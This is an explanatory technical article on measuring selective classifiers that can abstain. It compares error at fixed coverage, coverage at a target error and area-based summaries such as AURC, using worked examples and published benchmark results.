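# Error at a fixed coverage and coverage at a target error: measuring systems that can decline to answer

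## How a system that can abstain is scored

A selective system is a predictor paired with a rule for whether to answer or abstain in each case. The predictor might sort photographs, read printed digits or estimate a patient's risk of disease. Engineers have long called this classification with a reject option, and machine-learning researchers now mostly call it selective classification or selective prediction. When the system abstains, someone or something else must deal with the case, but this is often less harmful than a mistake. *Learning with Rejection*, a paper on algorithms for training such systems, gives the examples of ordering a further medical test and passing a caller from an automated telephone system to a customer representative.

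An ordinary classifier can be scored by its error rate alone. A fair score for a selective system must also reflect how many cases it answers, because it can usually lower its error rate by answering fewer. For example, a system that answers one easy case in a thousand, and gets it right, has an error rate of zero but is nearly useless. Researchers disagree about how to combine the two measures, but they use the same underlying definitions.

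### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

Take a predictor $f$ and an input $x$. Most selective systems attach to each prediction a confidence score $s(x)$, a number by which the cases rank from most to least trusted. A threshold $\theta$ turns the score into a decision:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta, \\ 0 \text{ (abstain)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

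Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases only. On $n$ labelled cases, with $\ell_i = 1$ when the prediction on case $i$ is wrong and $\ell_i = 0$ when it is right,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)}.$$

A system that answers $k$ of $n$ cases and gets $e$ of those answers wrong has coverage $k/n$ and selective risk $e/k$. If it answers nothing, selective risk is undefined. An operating point is a threshold together with the coverage and selective risk it produces. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves over its whole range.

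The formulas above describe a sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined both quantities over the whole distribution from which the cases come: coverage is $E[g(X)]$, and selective risk is $E[\ell \cdot g(X)]$ divided by coverage. They noted that both are unknown because the distribution is unknown. Test-set figures are therefore estimates, and selective risk is estimated from fewer cases than coverage because only answered cases count. With 1,000 test cases and 10% coverage, the error rate comes from 100 answers.

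The threshold rule is a convention and not always the best rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an extreme case in which some classifier under consideration is perfect and the system must never err. The best policy in that case is to abstain whenever two classifiers that both fit the training data disagree about the new case, and they remarked that this is not the same as thresholding a classifier's soft outputs. People still use thresholds in practice because thresholding takes little computation, works with an already trained predictor, and lets the user adjust how often the system abstains.

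### Where the idea came from

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Poor printing and equipment noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow gave the recogniser a "rejection channel" for them. Chow's paper on the design, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), offers two criteria for a good system. The first is to minimise the expected loss, with weights assigned to errors, rejections and correct readings, and the second is to minimise the error rate at a fixed rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) examined how the error rate changes across the full range of rejection rates. Chow observed there that rejection usually prevents fewer errors than the number of cases rejected, because some of those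 cases would have been read correctly.

Forty years later, El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the terms used today, selective classification and the risk-coverage trade-off. They asked which combinations of risk and coverage any learning algorithm could reach from a finite sample. In their example, a user who sets a 2% error limit and knows the trade-off can tell whether the limit is attainable and how much coverage would remain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the approach to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They preferred it to a cost-based approach because meaningful costs are often hard to set, and gave the example of setting a cost for a self-driving system's decision to hand control back to the driver.

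### Two systems with the same accuracy

The rest of the discussion uses two invented systems. Each gives 20 answers, ranked from most to least confident, and gets 6 wrong. System A's errors are at ranks 4, 12, 15, 17, 19 and 20, and System B's are at ranks 9, 10, 13, 14, 18 and 20. Lowering the confidence threshold adds one answer at a time, so each row of the table is a possible operating point.

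| Answers given | Coverage | A: errors so far | A: selective risk | B: errors so far | B: selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 25.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 1 | 20.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 30% | 1 | 16.7% | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 35% | 1 | 14.3% | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 40% | 1 | 12.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | 45% | 1 | 11.1% | 1 | 11.1% |
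| 10 | 50% | 1 | 10.0% | 2 | 20.0% |
| 11 | 55% | 1 | 9.1% | 2 | 18.2% |
| 12 | 60% | 2 | 16.7% | 2 | 16.7% |
| 13 | 65% | 2 | 15.4% | 3 | 23.1% |
| 14 | 70% | 2 | 14.3% | 4 | 28.6% |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 20.0% | 4 | 26.7% |
| 16 | 80% | 3 | 18.8% | 4 | 25.0% |
| 17 | 85% | 4 | 23.5% | 4 | 23.5% |
| 18 | 90% | 4 | 22.2% | 5 | 27.8% |
| 19 | 95% | 5 | 26.3% | 5 | 26.3% |
| 20 | 100% | 6 | 30.0% | 6 | 30.0% |

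A and B both get 30% wrong when they answer everything. B does better at low coverage because its eight most confident answers are all right, which keeps its curve at zero up to 40% coverage. A makes one confident mistake, at rank 4, which raises its curve from 0% to 25%. From 45% coverage onward, A's selective risk is never higher than B's, and at 70% it is half of B's.

A's curve falls for seven steps in a row after that early mistake, from 25% at rank 4 to 9.1% at rank 11. Selective risk can fall even as the system answers harder cases, because each correct answer adds to the number of answers without adding an error. If a system has made $e$ errors in $k$ answers and the next answer is right, its selective risk goes from $e/k$ to $e/(k+1)$, which is smaller whenever $e$ is above zero. The left end of any risk-coverage curve is jumpy because $k$ is small there. A's error at rank 4 adds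 25 percentage points, while its error at rank 20 adds fewer than 4.

If the score ranked cases by their true chance of error and the test set were very large, the curve could not fall, because each added slice of cases would be at least as error-prone as the average of the slices before it. A fall therefore means either that the score ranked some error-prone cases too high or that the sample is small and the fall is due to chance. Twenty answers are too few to tell reliably which is the case.

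Unlike selective risk, Chow's error rate can never fall as the system answers more, because Chow counted errors as a share of all cases, including the rejected ones. This rate equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. For A it is 5% at rank 4 (one error in 20 cases) and still 5% at rank 11. Anyone comparing an older error-reject plot with a modern risk-coverage plot needs to check which denominator each one uses.

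The predictor's accuracy determines the right-hand end of the curve, and the ranking determines the rest. With 6 errors in 20, an ideal score would put all the errors at ranks 15 to 20. Selective risk would then stay at zero up to 70% coverage and rise to 6.7% at 75% and 30% at full coverage. A shuffled ranking would give a selective risk of 30% on average at every coverage. A and B lie between these extremes.

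Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments show how much the ranking of predictions can affect the error rate at a fixed coverage. They took one trained network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ranked its predictions by two different confidence scores. The first was the largest output of the network's final layer. The second came from running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varied. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. On two smaller image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores gave nearly the same curves of error against coverage, so the ImageNet result does not show that the first score is better in general.

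### Ranking versus calibrated probability

The table depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not on their values. Taking the logarithm or the square of every score, all of which are positive, leaves the errors at the same ranks, so the curve does not change. Geifman and El-Yaniv relied on this when they used the outputs of a network's final layer. Selection requires only that these outputs give a sensible order, so it is unaffected by some authors' objection to reading them as probabilities. People are tempted to read them that way because they are positive and sum to 1.

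Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that a proper score is enough to build an optimal selection rule. A score is proper if it preserves the order of the cases by conditional expected risk, which is the expected loss from the prediction on each case. When several cases share the score at the threshold, a plain threshold must accept all of them or none, so the optimal rule may have to accept each with some fixed probability to hit the target. A rescaling that merges distinct scores therefore changes the curve by removing some of the available operating points.

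Calibration is a separate property. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 are right. A calibrated score may still not rank answers usefully. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the example of an estimator that assigns the same average probability to every input. If system A gave all 20 of its answers a confidence of 0.7, the score would be perfectly calibrated on this set, since 14 of the 20 are right. But it would be useless for abstaining, because every threshold would admit either all the answers or none.

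Conversely, a system can have an excellent risk-coverage curve even though its scores are meaningless as probabilities. Chow's 1970 results assumed that the designer knows the true probability $m$ that each reading is correct. The best rule then rejects a case when $m$ drops below a cut-off, and the error rate is the sum of $1 - m$ over the accepted cases, divided by the number of all cases. This calculation needs no labels, but it can't be done from a ranking alone. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of rejection in pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes instead.

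Some users need the probability itself. Fisch and colleagues described a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, and a selective system may well give it, but a doctor who knew about the 30% chance might choose a different care plan. A risk-coverage curve does not reflect that difference, because it measures only whether the answer was right.

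Rescaling the scores leaves the curve unchanged, but it can change which answers pass a fixed numerical threshold. Suppose A's score at rank $k$ is $1 - 0.02k$, so that the scores run from 0.98 down to 0.60. A threshold of 0.78 admits the top 11 answers, for 55% coverage and 9.1% selective risk. An engineer then updates the software to output the square of each score but keeps the same threshold. The score at rank 5 becomes 0.81, which still passes, but the score at rank 6 becomes 0.774 and fails. Coverage drops to 25% and selective risk rises to 20%, even though the predictor, the ranking and the curve haven't changed. An engineer who knows the cause can easily restore the old operating point by squaring the threshold too, which gives 0.6084. Recalibrating a deployed model can cause the same problem whenever it changes the scores and nobody changes the threshold to match.

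### From a curve to a number

Curves that cross are little help to a buyer choosing between A and B, or to a researcher ranking thirty systems. At 40% coverage B makes no errors while A gets one answer in eight wrong, but at 70% A is clearly ahead. Franc and colleagues proved that, when the underlying distribution is known, the same kind of system is optimal whether the goal is to minimise a total penalty, to maximise coverage under a risk limit or to minimise risk at a required coverage. That system combines the classifier with the lowest expected loss and a threshold on conditional risk. Real systems fall short of this ideal at different coverages, so their curves can cross.

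Evaluators commonly summarize the curve of error against coverage in one of three ways. They can report one operating point, either the error at a chosen coverage or the highest coverage that keeps the error under a chosen limit. They can average over the whole curve and report the area under it. Or they can set a penalty for errors and report a single score that takes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into account.

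## The case for reporting one operating point

A deployed system runs at one threshold at a time, and whoever sets that threshold usually works under one of two constraints. A clinic that takes 1,000 scans a day and has radiologists to read 300 of them needs the system to answer the other 700. Its managers want to know how many of those 700 answers will be wrong. A company whose contract allows 2% errors wants to know how much of the work the system can take over within that limit.

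The clinic needs the risk at fixed coverage, which is the selective risk at the threshold where the system answers a chosen share of cases. The company needs the coverage at target risk, which is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays at or below a stated limit.

The argument for reporting only these numbers is that every other point on the curve describes a system this user will never run. Suppose the clinic is choosing between the invented systems A and B. At 70% coverage, A would get about 100 of the 700 answers wrong and B about 200. B makes no errors on its most confident 40% of cases, but that doesn't help the clinic, and a summary that counts this in B's favor could lead the clinic to buy the wrong system.

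Neither number requires anyone to weigh an error against an abstention. Franc and colleagues point out that this can be hard even in principle, because the losses from each may come in different physical units. Both numbers are also easy to check after deployment. The clinic can count the answered scans every evening and estimate the error rate by having a radiologist re-read a sample of them.

Some users have a particularly clear need for an error ceiling. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, consider people with visual impairments who ask an assistant about a photograph. They probably can't verify the answer themselves, so a wrong answer may mislead them, whereas "I don't know" would not.

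### The two constrained problems

Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the system answers case $x$, let $\phi(c)$ be the resulting coverage and let $R(c)$ be the selective risk. The company with the error ceiling $\lambda$ wants to solve

$$\max_{c}\ \phi(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(c) \le \lambda,$$

and the clinic with the required coverage $\omega$ wants to solve

$$\min_{c}\ R(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(c) \ge \omega.$$

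Franc and colleagues call maximizing coverage at a target error the bounded-improvement model, a name they take from a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. They call minimizing error at a fixed coverage the bounded-coverage model, and they knew of no earlier formal definition of it. Chow's 1957 criterion comes very close, though, because Chow's error rate and selective risk differ only by a constant factor once coverage is fixed.

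For a given predictor, let $r(x)$ be the conditional expected risk, which for right-or-wrong answers is the chance that the answer to $x$ is wrong. The rule that Franc and colleagues found optimal for both problems has this form:

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < \alpha, \\ \nu & \text{if } r(x) = \alpha, \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > \alpha. \end{cases}$$

The system answers cases whose risk is below the cut-off $\alpha$, rejects those above it, and chooses randomly for cases exactly at the cut-off, with a probability set by $\nu$. Only $\alpha$ and $\nu$ depend on which problem the user has.

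Suppose the ceiling on the error rate is 10%. Half of all cases have a 2% chance of error, another 30% have a 10% chance, and the remaining 20% have a 40% chance. Answering only the two safer groups gives 80% coverage and an error rate of $(0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.10)/0.8 = 5\%$, while answering everything gives an error rate of 12%. The optimal rule answers the two safer groups and uses the coin to select a random two-thirds of the riskiest group, for 93.3% coverage and an error rate of exactly 10%. A clinic that required 90% coverage would instead answer half of the riskiest group, with an error rate of 8.9%.

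In the example, the best rule under a 10% error ceiling still answers some cases that the system gets wrong 40% of the time. The ceiling applies to the average over all answers, so very safe answers can offset risky ones. Franc and colleagues' cut-off for this problem is therefore never below the ceiling, and it can be far above it. Someone who wants every answer to have at most a 10% chance of error has to set $\alpha$ at 10%, which lowers coverage by 13 points in the example.

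An operator might also dislike treating two patients with identical scores differently because of a coin toss. They can drop the coin toss and stay at 80% coverage. If the scores are continuous, practically no cases tie at the cut-off, so no coin toss is needed.

The two problems also need different data. The cut-off for a required coverage depends only on the distribution of the scores, so unlabelled cases are enough to estimate it. The cut-off for an error ceiling also depends on how often the predictor is wrong, and estimating that requires labels.

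### Reading the numbers off a ranked list

In practice nobody knows $r(x)$, so evaluators rank the test cases by confidence. To measure risk at a fixed coverage $\omega$, they count the errors among the top $k = \lceil \omega n \rceil$ of the $n$ cases and divide by $k$. System A has 2 errors in its top 14, so its risk at 70% coverage is 14.3%. To measure coverage at a target risk, they compute the error rate of the top $k$ cases for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, and report $k/n$ for the largest $k$ whose error rate is at or below the target.

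This sounds unambiguous, but several conventions can change the result, sometimes by a lot.

An evaluator needs a convention for curves that cross the ceiling more than once. At a 10% ceiling, A is within the limit for its first three answers, exceeds it with the confident mistake at rank 4, and is within it again at ranks 10 and 11. The last-crossing convention takes the largest coverage that meets the ceiling, which gives A 55%. The first-crossing convention stops at the first violation, which gives A 15%. B crosses the ceiling only once, so it scores 40% under both. A therefore beats B under the last-crossing convention and loses to it under the first-crossing convention.

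If coverage at a target error is defined as a maximum, it is read at the last point where the error curve crosses the target. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, use the "maximum possible coverage for a desired risk level", and Whitehead and colleagues also compute a maximum. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, look for the "largest consecutive subset" of questions that stays within the risk limit. That could mean the longest stretch from the top of the ranked list whose overall error rate is within the limit, or the stretch that ends just before the error rate first exceeds it.

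The last crossing seems the better default because it matches the definition. The first crossing is also extremely sensitive to early mistakes. With a 1% ceiling, one error anywhere in the top 99 answers ends the count, even if the next 10,000 answers are right. There is still a reasonable case for the first crossing. A's 55% depends on a dip in the curve that may be luck, and an operator who cautiously raises the threshold until A answers only its top four cases will raise the error rate from 9.1% to 25%. A large gap between the two crossings is worth reporting, especially on a large test set, where chance is an unlikely explanation.

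Ties cause a different problem, because a threshold can't separate cases with the same score. Franc and colleagues break ties by case index, so their curve has a point for every $k$, including points that no threshold can reach. Suppose A gives the same score to its answers at ranks 9 to 12, three of which are right and one wrong. A threshold can then admit 8 answers or 12, but no number in between. The error rates at those two points are 12.5% and 16.7%, so the largest coverage under a 10% ceiling drops from 55% to 15%. Admitting tied cases at random doesn't help, since the expected error rate is then between 12.5% and 16.7%. With ties broken by index, A's coverage stays at 55% only because the wrong answer happens to come last of the four in the file.

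Ties are common when a language model states its own confidence, because it tends to use round numbers. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) found that the confidences reported by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash clustered at values such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.92 cut coverage from 63.0% to 17.3%. A user who wanted to know the risk at 40% coverage would have found no threshold that gave that coverage.

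The meaning of a risk figure also depends on how errors are scored. In the data that Whitehead and colleagues used, ten people answered each question, and a model's answer earns full credit if it matches at least four of them. By their formula, matching three people earns 0.9, matching two earns 0.6 and matching one earns 0.3. Selective risk is the average missing credit among the answered questions, so a 1% risk over 100 answers can mean one completely wrong answer or ten answers that each matched three of the ten people. A blind user would experience these two cases very differently, even though both meet the same 1% ceiling.

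### When no coverage meets the ceiling

Sometimes no threshold keeps the error rate under the ceiling. Whitehead and colleagues tried a confidence score computed from the image but not the question. Its coverage was 0.00% at error ceilings of 1%, 5% and 10%, and 10.18% at a ceiling of 20%.

Zero is a sensible entry in such a table, because a system that always abstains makes no errors. Strictly speaking, though, selective risk is undefined at zero coverage, and Franc and colleagues assume that a solution exists. Reporting that the system missed the error ceiling, along with its lowest error rate and the coverage at that rate, is more informative. A reader can then tell a system whose lowest error rate was 1.2% from one whose lowest was 15%. If the evaluator averages over several datasets or training runs, the failures have to stay in the average as zeros, because leaving them out would reward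 a system for failing completely on its worst dataset.

Very small coverage values deserve almost as much suspicion. A score based on the question alone reached 0.02% coverage at 1% risk on Whitehead and colleagues' validation set of about 22,000 questions. That is about four questions, and answering four easy ones correctly is weak evidence of a 1% error rate. Ortiz leaves out every operating point with fewer than 50 accepted answers. This helps, but 50 is still far too few to verify a strict error limit, because a system with a true error rate of 5% gets 50 answers in a row right about 8% of the time.

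A system whose error rate is below the ceiling even when it answers every question scores 100% coverage. Any two such systems tie, however different they are, and only a stricter ceiling can separate them.

### What a perfect ranking could reach

A coverage of 55% is hard to judge without knowing what was possible. Take a predictor with accuracy $a$ and suppose the confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The system can answer a share $a$ of the cases without any error. If it goes on to a coverage $C$ above $a$, the additional answers are all wrong, so the selective risk is $(C - a)/C$. Keeping this at or below the ceiling $\lambda$ requires

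$$C \le \frac{a}{1-\lambda},$$

with a maximum of 100%. Turned around, the lowest possible risk at coverage $C$ is $1 - a/C$, or zero if $C$ is below $a$.

A and B both have an accuracy of 70%, so with a 10% error ceiling their coverage can't exceed $0.7/0.9 = 77.8\%$. On a list of 20 cases, the highest coverage they can reach is 75%. A's coverage of 55% and B's of 40% look better compared with 75% than with 100%.

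Kamath and colleagues report the best possible coverage for their question-answering models, which provides a check on the formula. For a model trained on a single dataset, it is 74.92% at a risk of 20% and 66.59% at a risk of 10%. Multiplying these by 0.8 and 0.9 respectively gives 59.94% and 59.93%, so both imply the same accuracy of about 59.9%. For models with some additional training data, the figures are 76.80% and 68.26%, which both imply an accuracy of 61.4%.

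The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, so when answers can earn partial credit, it overestimates the best possible coverage at strict ceilings. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate model in Whitehead and colleagues' study, has an accuracy of 70.01%. At a 20% ceiling the formula gives 87.51%, which matches the best possible coverage they report. At a 1% ceiling it gives 70.72%, but they report 65.71%. The formula is too high there because some of the model's credit comes from partly right answers, and giving any of those adds to the risk. If CLIP-ViL answers every question on which it earns any credit and no others, its coverage is 77.67% and its risk is 9.86%. The formula is therefore exact for ceilings above 9.86% and too high for ceilings below that.

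### Coverage at risk in visual question answering

Whitehead and colleagues' results are from 2022, and later models perform much better. The results are still useful because they are the clearest published example of a case where a single operating point shows a user something that accuracy and the area under the curve do not.

The task is to answer free-form questions about photographs from the VQA v2 dataset. The labels of the official test set are not public, so Whitehead and colleagues split the 214,000 validation questions. They used about 86,000 to validate the answering models and train the confidence scores, 22,000 to validate the scores, and 106,000 for the final evaluation. Of the four models they compared, Pythia is an optimised version of an older, widely used design, ViLBERT and VisualBERT are transformers that process images and text together, and CLIP-ViL uses the image encoder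 from OpenAI's CLIP.

The simplest confidence score was the softmax score, the highest probability that the model assigns to any answer. The most elaborate was the Selector, a small additional network that uses the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer to predict how much credit the answer will earn. The table gives maximum coverages on the test questions, with thresholds chosen using those same questions. No deployed system could have chosen thresholds this way, but Whitehead and colleagues did so to compare the scores without the effect of a particular method for picking thresholds.

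| Model and score | Accuracy | Area under curve (lower is better) | Coverage at 1% risk | at 5% | at 10% | at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia, softmax | 64.63 | 14.53 | 5.84 | 24.03 | 39.71 | 68.63 |
| ViLBERT, softmax | 67.51 | 12.37 | 7.49 | 28.56 | 46.67 | 77.40 |
| VisualBERT, softmax | 68.44 | 11.78 | 6.85 | 30.34 | 49.22 | 79.33 |
| CLIP-ViL, softmax | 70.01 | 10.81 | 6.83 | 34.08 | 54.00 | 82.30 |
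| Pythia, Selector | 64.63 | 13.94 | 8.30 | 25.87 | 41.71 | 71.37 |
| ViLBERT, Selector | 67.51 | 11.97 | 11.26 | 31.07 | 48.24 | 77.59 |
| VisualBERT, Selector | 68.44 | 11.41 | 10.67 | 33.07 | 50.50 | 79.60 |
| CLIP-ViL, Selector | 70.01 | 10.18 | 15.66 | 37.92 | 55.81 | 82.74 |

*All figures in per cent, from Whitehead and colleagues.*

With softmax scores, CLIP-ViL beats ViLBERT by 2.5 points on accuracy. It also has a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve and higher coverage at 5%, 10% and 20% risk. But at 1% risk, it answers 6.83% of the questions, while ViLBERT answers 7.49%. A user who can tolerate only one error per hundred answers would do better with ViLBERT, but couldn't tell this from the accuracy or the area.

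The gap of 0.66 points amounts to about 700 questions on a test set of this size, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to be the main reason to doubt the reversal. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because the CLIP-ViL figure is an average over ten runs, while the ViLBERT figure comes from a single existing model. Dancette and colleagues later reported 4.97% for CLIP-ViL with softmax scores on the same test questions, 1.86 points below the earlier average, although the two papers' figures at 10% risk differ by less than half a point. It would therefore be rash to conclude that ViLBERT's design is inherently better at 1% risk. It seems safe to say that coverage is much noisier at a very strict ceiling than at a loose one, and that a model that leads in accuracy or area won't necessarily lead in coverage at a very strict ceiling.

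The Selector results are similar, but the effect is much larger. For CLIP-ViL, replacing the softmax score with the Selector raised coverage at 1% risk from 6.83% to 15.66%, which is 2.3 times as many questions. The area fell by only about 6%, from 10.81 to 10.18, and coverage at 20% risk hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the area might decide that the Selector wasn't worth using. Coverage at 1% risk was still far below the 65.71% that a perfect ranking would allow.

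Whitehead and colleagues also tried using the Selector's training questions to train CLIP-ViL, which raised its accuracy on their validation set from 69.70% to 70.52%. With softmax scores, this model reached 83.25% coverage at 20% risk, compared with 82.27% for the Selector. At 1% risk it reached 6.57%, compared with 12.92% for the Selector. The best use of the same labelled questions therefore depends on how much error the user will accept. A developer can't make that decision from the accuracy, and could learn from the area under the risk-coverage curve only which option is better on average.

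Dancette and colleagues later raised coverage at 1% risk to 32.92%, using a larger model, OFA-Large, and a selector that learned from the mistakes of models trained on other parts of the data. They too saw accuracy rise while coverage at 1% risk fell. With additional training data, OFA-Large's accuracy rose from 77.53% to 77.79%, but its coverage with softmax scores fell from 20.57% to 16.31%.

### What researchers report in 2026

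Researchers still report single operating points, but they fix different things.

Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, report coverage at a target error rate, using a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Their systems identify molecules from tandem mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments, by ranking candidate structures from a database. Wrong identifications can delay a diagnosis or feed into decisions about chemical pollution, so the team expects a laboratory to start with an error rate it can tolerate. To compare confidence scores, they instead use a rescaled area under the curve, which is meant to separate the quality of the ranking from the accuracy of the model. Using both measures seems right, because a laboratory has an error limit to meet and a researcher who is still designing a score doesn't have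 one yet.

However, their headline coverage of up to 87% is for a target risk of 50%, where an answer counts as right if the true molecule is among the top 20 candidates. Their main model meets that standard for 47.57% of spectra, so its error rate when it answers everything is 52.43%, less than three points above the target. A perfect ranking of the spectra by confidence would reach about 95% coverage. If only the top candidate counts, accuracy is 13.12%, and even a perfect ranking couldn't cover more than about 26% at the same target. This supports their view that coverage for exact identification is low mostly because the task is hard, not because of the confidence scores.

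Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, fix the coverage. They tested six language models on checking scientific claims and answering biomedical questions, and they report the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as "practically relevant operating points", along with the area under the curve. Reporting risk at fixed coverage fits their stated goal of minimising selective risk under a coverage constraint.

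These figures are less encouraging than the paper's summary, which says that abstaining substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage. On the biomedical questions in PubMedQA, all six models have a higher error rate at 80% coverage than at full coverage. Flan-T5, the most accurate of the six on this set, gets 44% wrong when it answers everything and 46.3% of its answers wrong when it abstains on the least confident fifth. Its error rate on the questions it declined is therefore roughly 35%, lower than on those it answered. Flan-T5's area is 0.389, below its full-coverage error of 0.44, probably because abstaining helps at low coverage. The area alone would suggest that abstaining helps, although it does not at the coverages the paper presents as practical. On the scientific claims in SciFact, abstaining on a fifth of the cases does reduce the error rate, from about 60% to about 50%.

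Ortiz fixes the threshold, rather than coverage or risk, and reports both resulting numbers. On 300 questions about short videos, a threshold of 0.71 gave 63.7% coverage and 9.4% risk, compared with 98.7% and 23.6% with no threshold. He wanted abstention to depend only on a setting that the system's designer controls and can audit, and he wanted to keep that setting unchanged while he degraded the videos. Reporting both numbers suits this purpose and avoids implying that the threshold will produce an exact coverage. It's less convenient for choosing between systems, since one may have both higher coverage and higher risk. The numbers are also rough, since the 9.4% risk comes from 18 errors in 191 answers and is compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 14%.

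None of these three papers takes its operating point from an actual user with a known workload or error limit, which is the weakness in the case for reporting just one. A benchmark designer doesn't know that the clinic needs 70% coverage. Whitehead and colleagues dealt with this by reporting four ceilings, on the grounds that the risk people will tolerate depends heavily on the situation. If they had reported only the 5% ceiling, CLIP-ViL would have led under both scores, and the user with the 1% ceiling would have picked the wrong softmax model.

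## The case for averaging over the whole curve

Someone who invents a new confidence score rarely knows who will use it, so publishing results for a single operating point means guessing what those users will need. As with systems A and B, that guess can determine which method looks best.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) compare evaluating a selective system at a single operating point to judging a medical test at a single cut-off. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Moving the cut-off to improve one worsens the other, so the sensitivity at one chosen specificity can be highly misleading about the test in general. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, an area that summarizes the trade-off over all cut-offs. Traub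 and colleagues want an equivalent for selective systems. They accept that a single operating point is useful for telling a patient or end user the risk in a particular deployment, but they don't think it can guide the development of new methods.

### AURC and excess AURC

The most common whole-curve measure is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. With $R_k$ as the selective risk among the $k$ most confident answers,

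$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k .$$

It is simply the average of a selective-risk column like the ones in the table for A and B, and lower is better.

AURC depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy $a$. Averaging the selective risk of a perfect ranking over all coverages $C$ gives, on a large test set,

$$\text{AURC}^{*} = \int_a^1 \left(1 - \frac{a}{C}\right) dC = 1 - a + a\ln a .$$

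At 70% accuracy, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.05. At the 13.12% accuracy that Jürgens and colleagues report for exact identification of molecules, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.60. A shuffled ranking at 70% accuracy gets 0.30, so a useless confidence score on an easy task would have a better (lower) AURC than a perfect one on a hard task.

Excess AURC is meant to fix this by subtracting the area under the perfect ranking's curve from the area under the system's own. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) describe it in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* as the gap between the two curves, integrated over all coverages.

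The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, though. A shuffled ranking has an AURC of $1 - a$ and therefore an excess AURC of $-a\ln a$, which is 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. The score is equally useless in both cases, but its excess AURC is five times as large at 70% accuracy. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) also found that excess AURC remains sensitive to accuracy.

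The perfect ranking may also be impossible to reach. If every case has a 30% chance of error and nothing in the input shows which ones will go wrong, no score can rank them better than chance. Excess AURC would still be 0.25, which suggests room for improvement where there is none. Rabanser and Papernot call this source of the gap Bayes noise.

### Who has a random coverage target?

Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk for a required coverage chosen uniformly at random between 0% and 100%.

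It's hard to find a user like this. The clinic needs 70% coverage every day. A vendor with many customers comes closer, but as many of them would have to want 0% to 10% of their cases answered as want 80% to 90%. Very low coverage does occur in practice when users set a strict error ceiling, but it results from the error rate they asked for.

Researchers who report operating points alongside AURC don't seem to believe in a uniform target either. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classification, reports the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. Like Abdaljalil and colleagues, it reports no operating point below 50% coverage, although half of the values that go into AURC come from that range.

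The reading fits users with an error ceiling even less well. If the curve never falls, $1 - \text{AURC}$ is the average coverage at target risk over ceilings spread uniformly between 0% and 100%. A system with a 5% error rate at full coverage could answer everything under 95% of those ceilings.

A defender of AURC can reply that the uniform draw only represents not knowing the target. That's reasonable for a confidence score that might be used anywhere, but less convincing for a system that reads scans, because its developer can be fairly sure that no clinic will buy it to read only one scan in twenty.

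### Counting errors against all cases

Traub and colleagues agree that developers need an area, but they think AURC averages the wrong quantity. Selective risk is conditional on the system having answered, which suits a patient whose case it has already answered. A developer comparing methods hasn't set a threshold yet, so there are no accepted cases to condition on. Traub and colleagues argue that the developer should look at the chance that any incoming case ends in a "silent failure", meaning that the system both answers it and gets it wrong. They call this the generalized risk:

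$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\, g(x_i) = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}.$$

This is the same quantity as Chow's error rate. AUGRC is the area under the curve that plots it against coverage.

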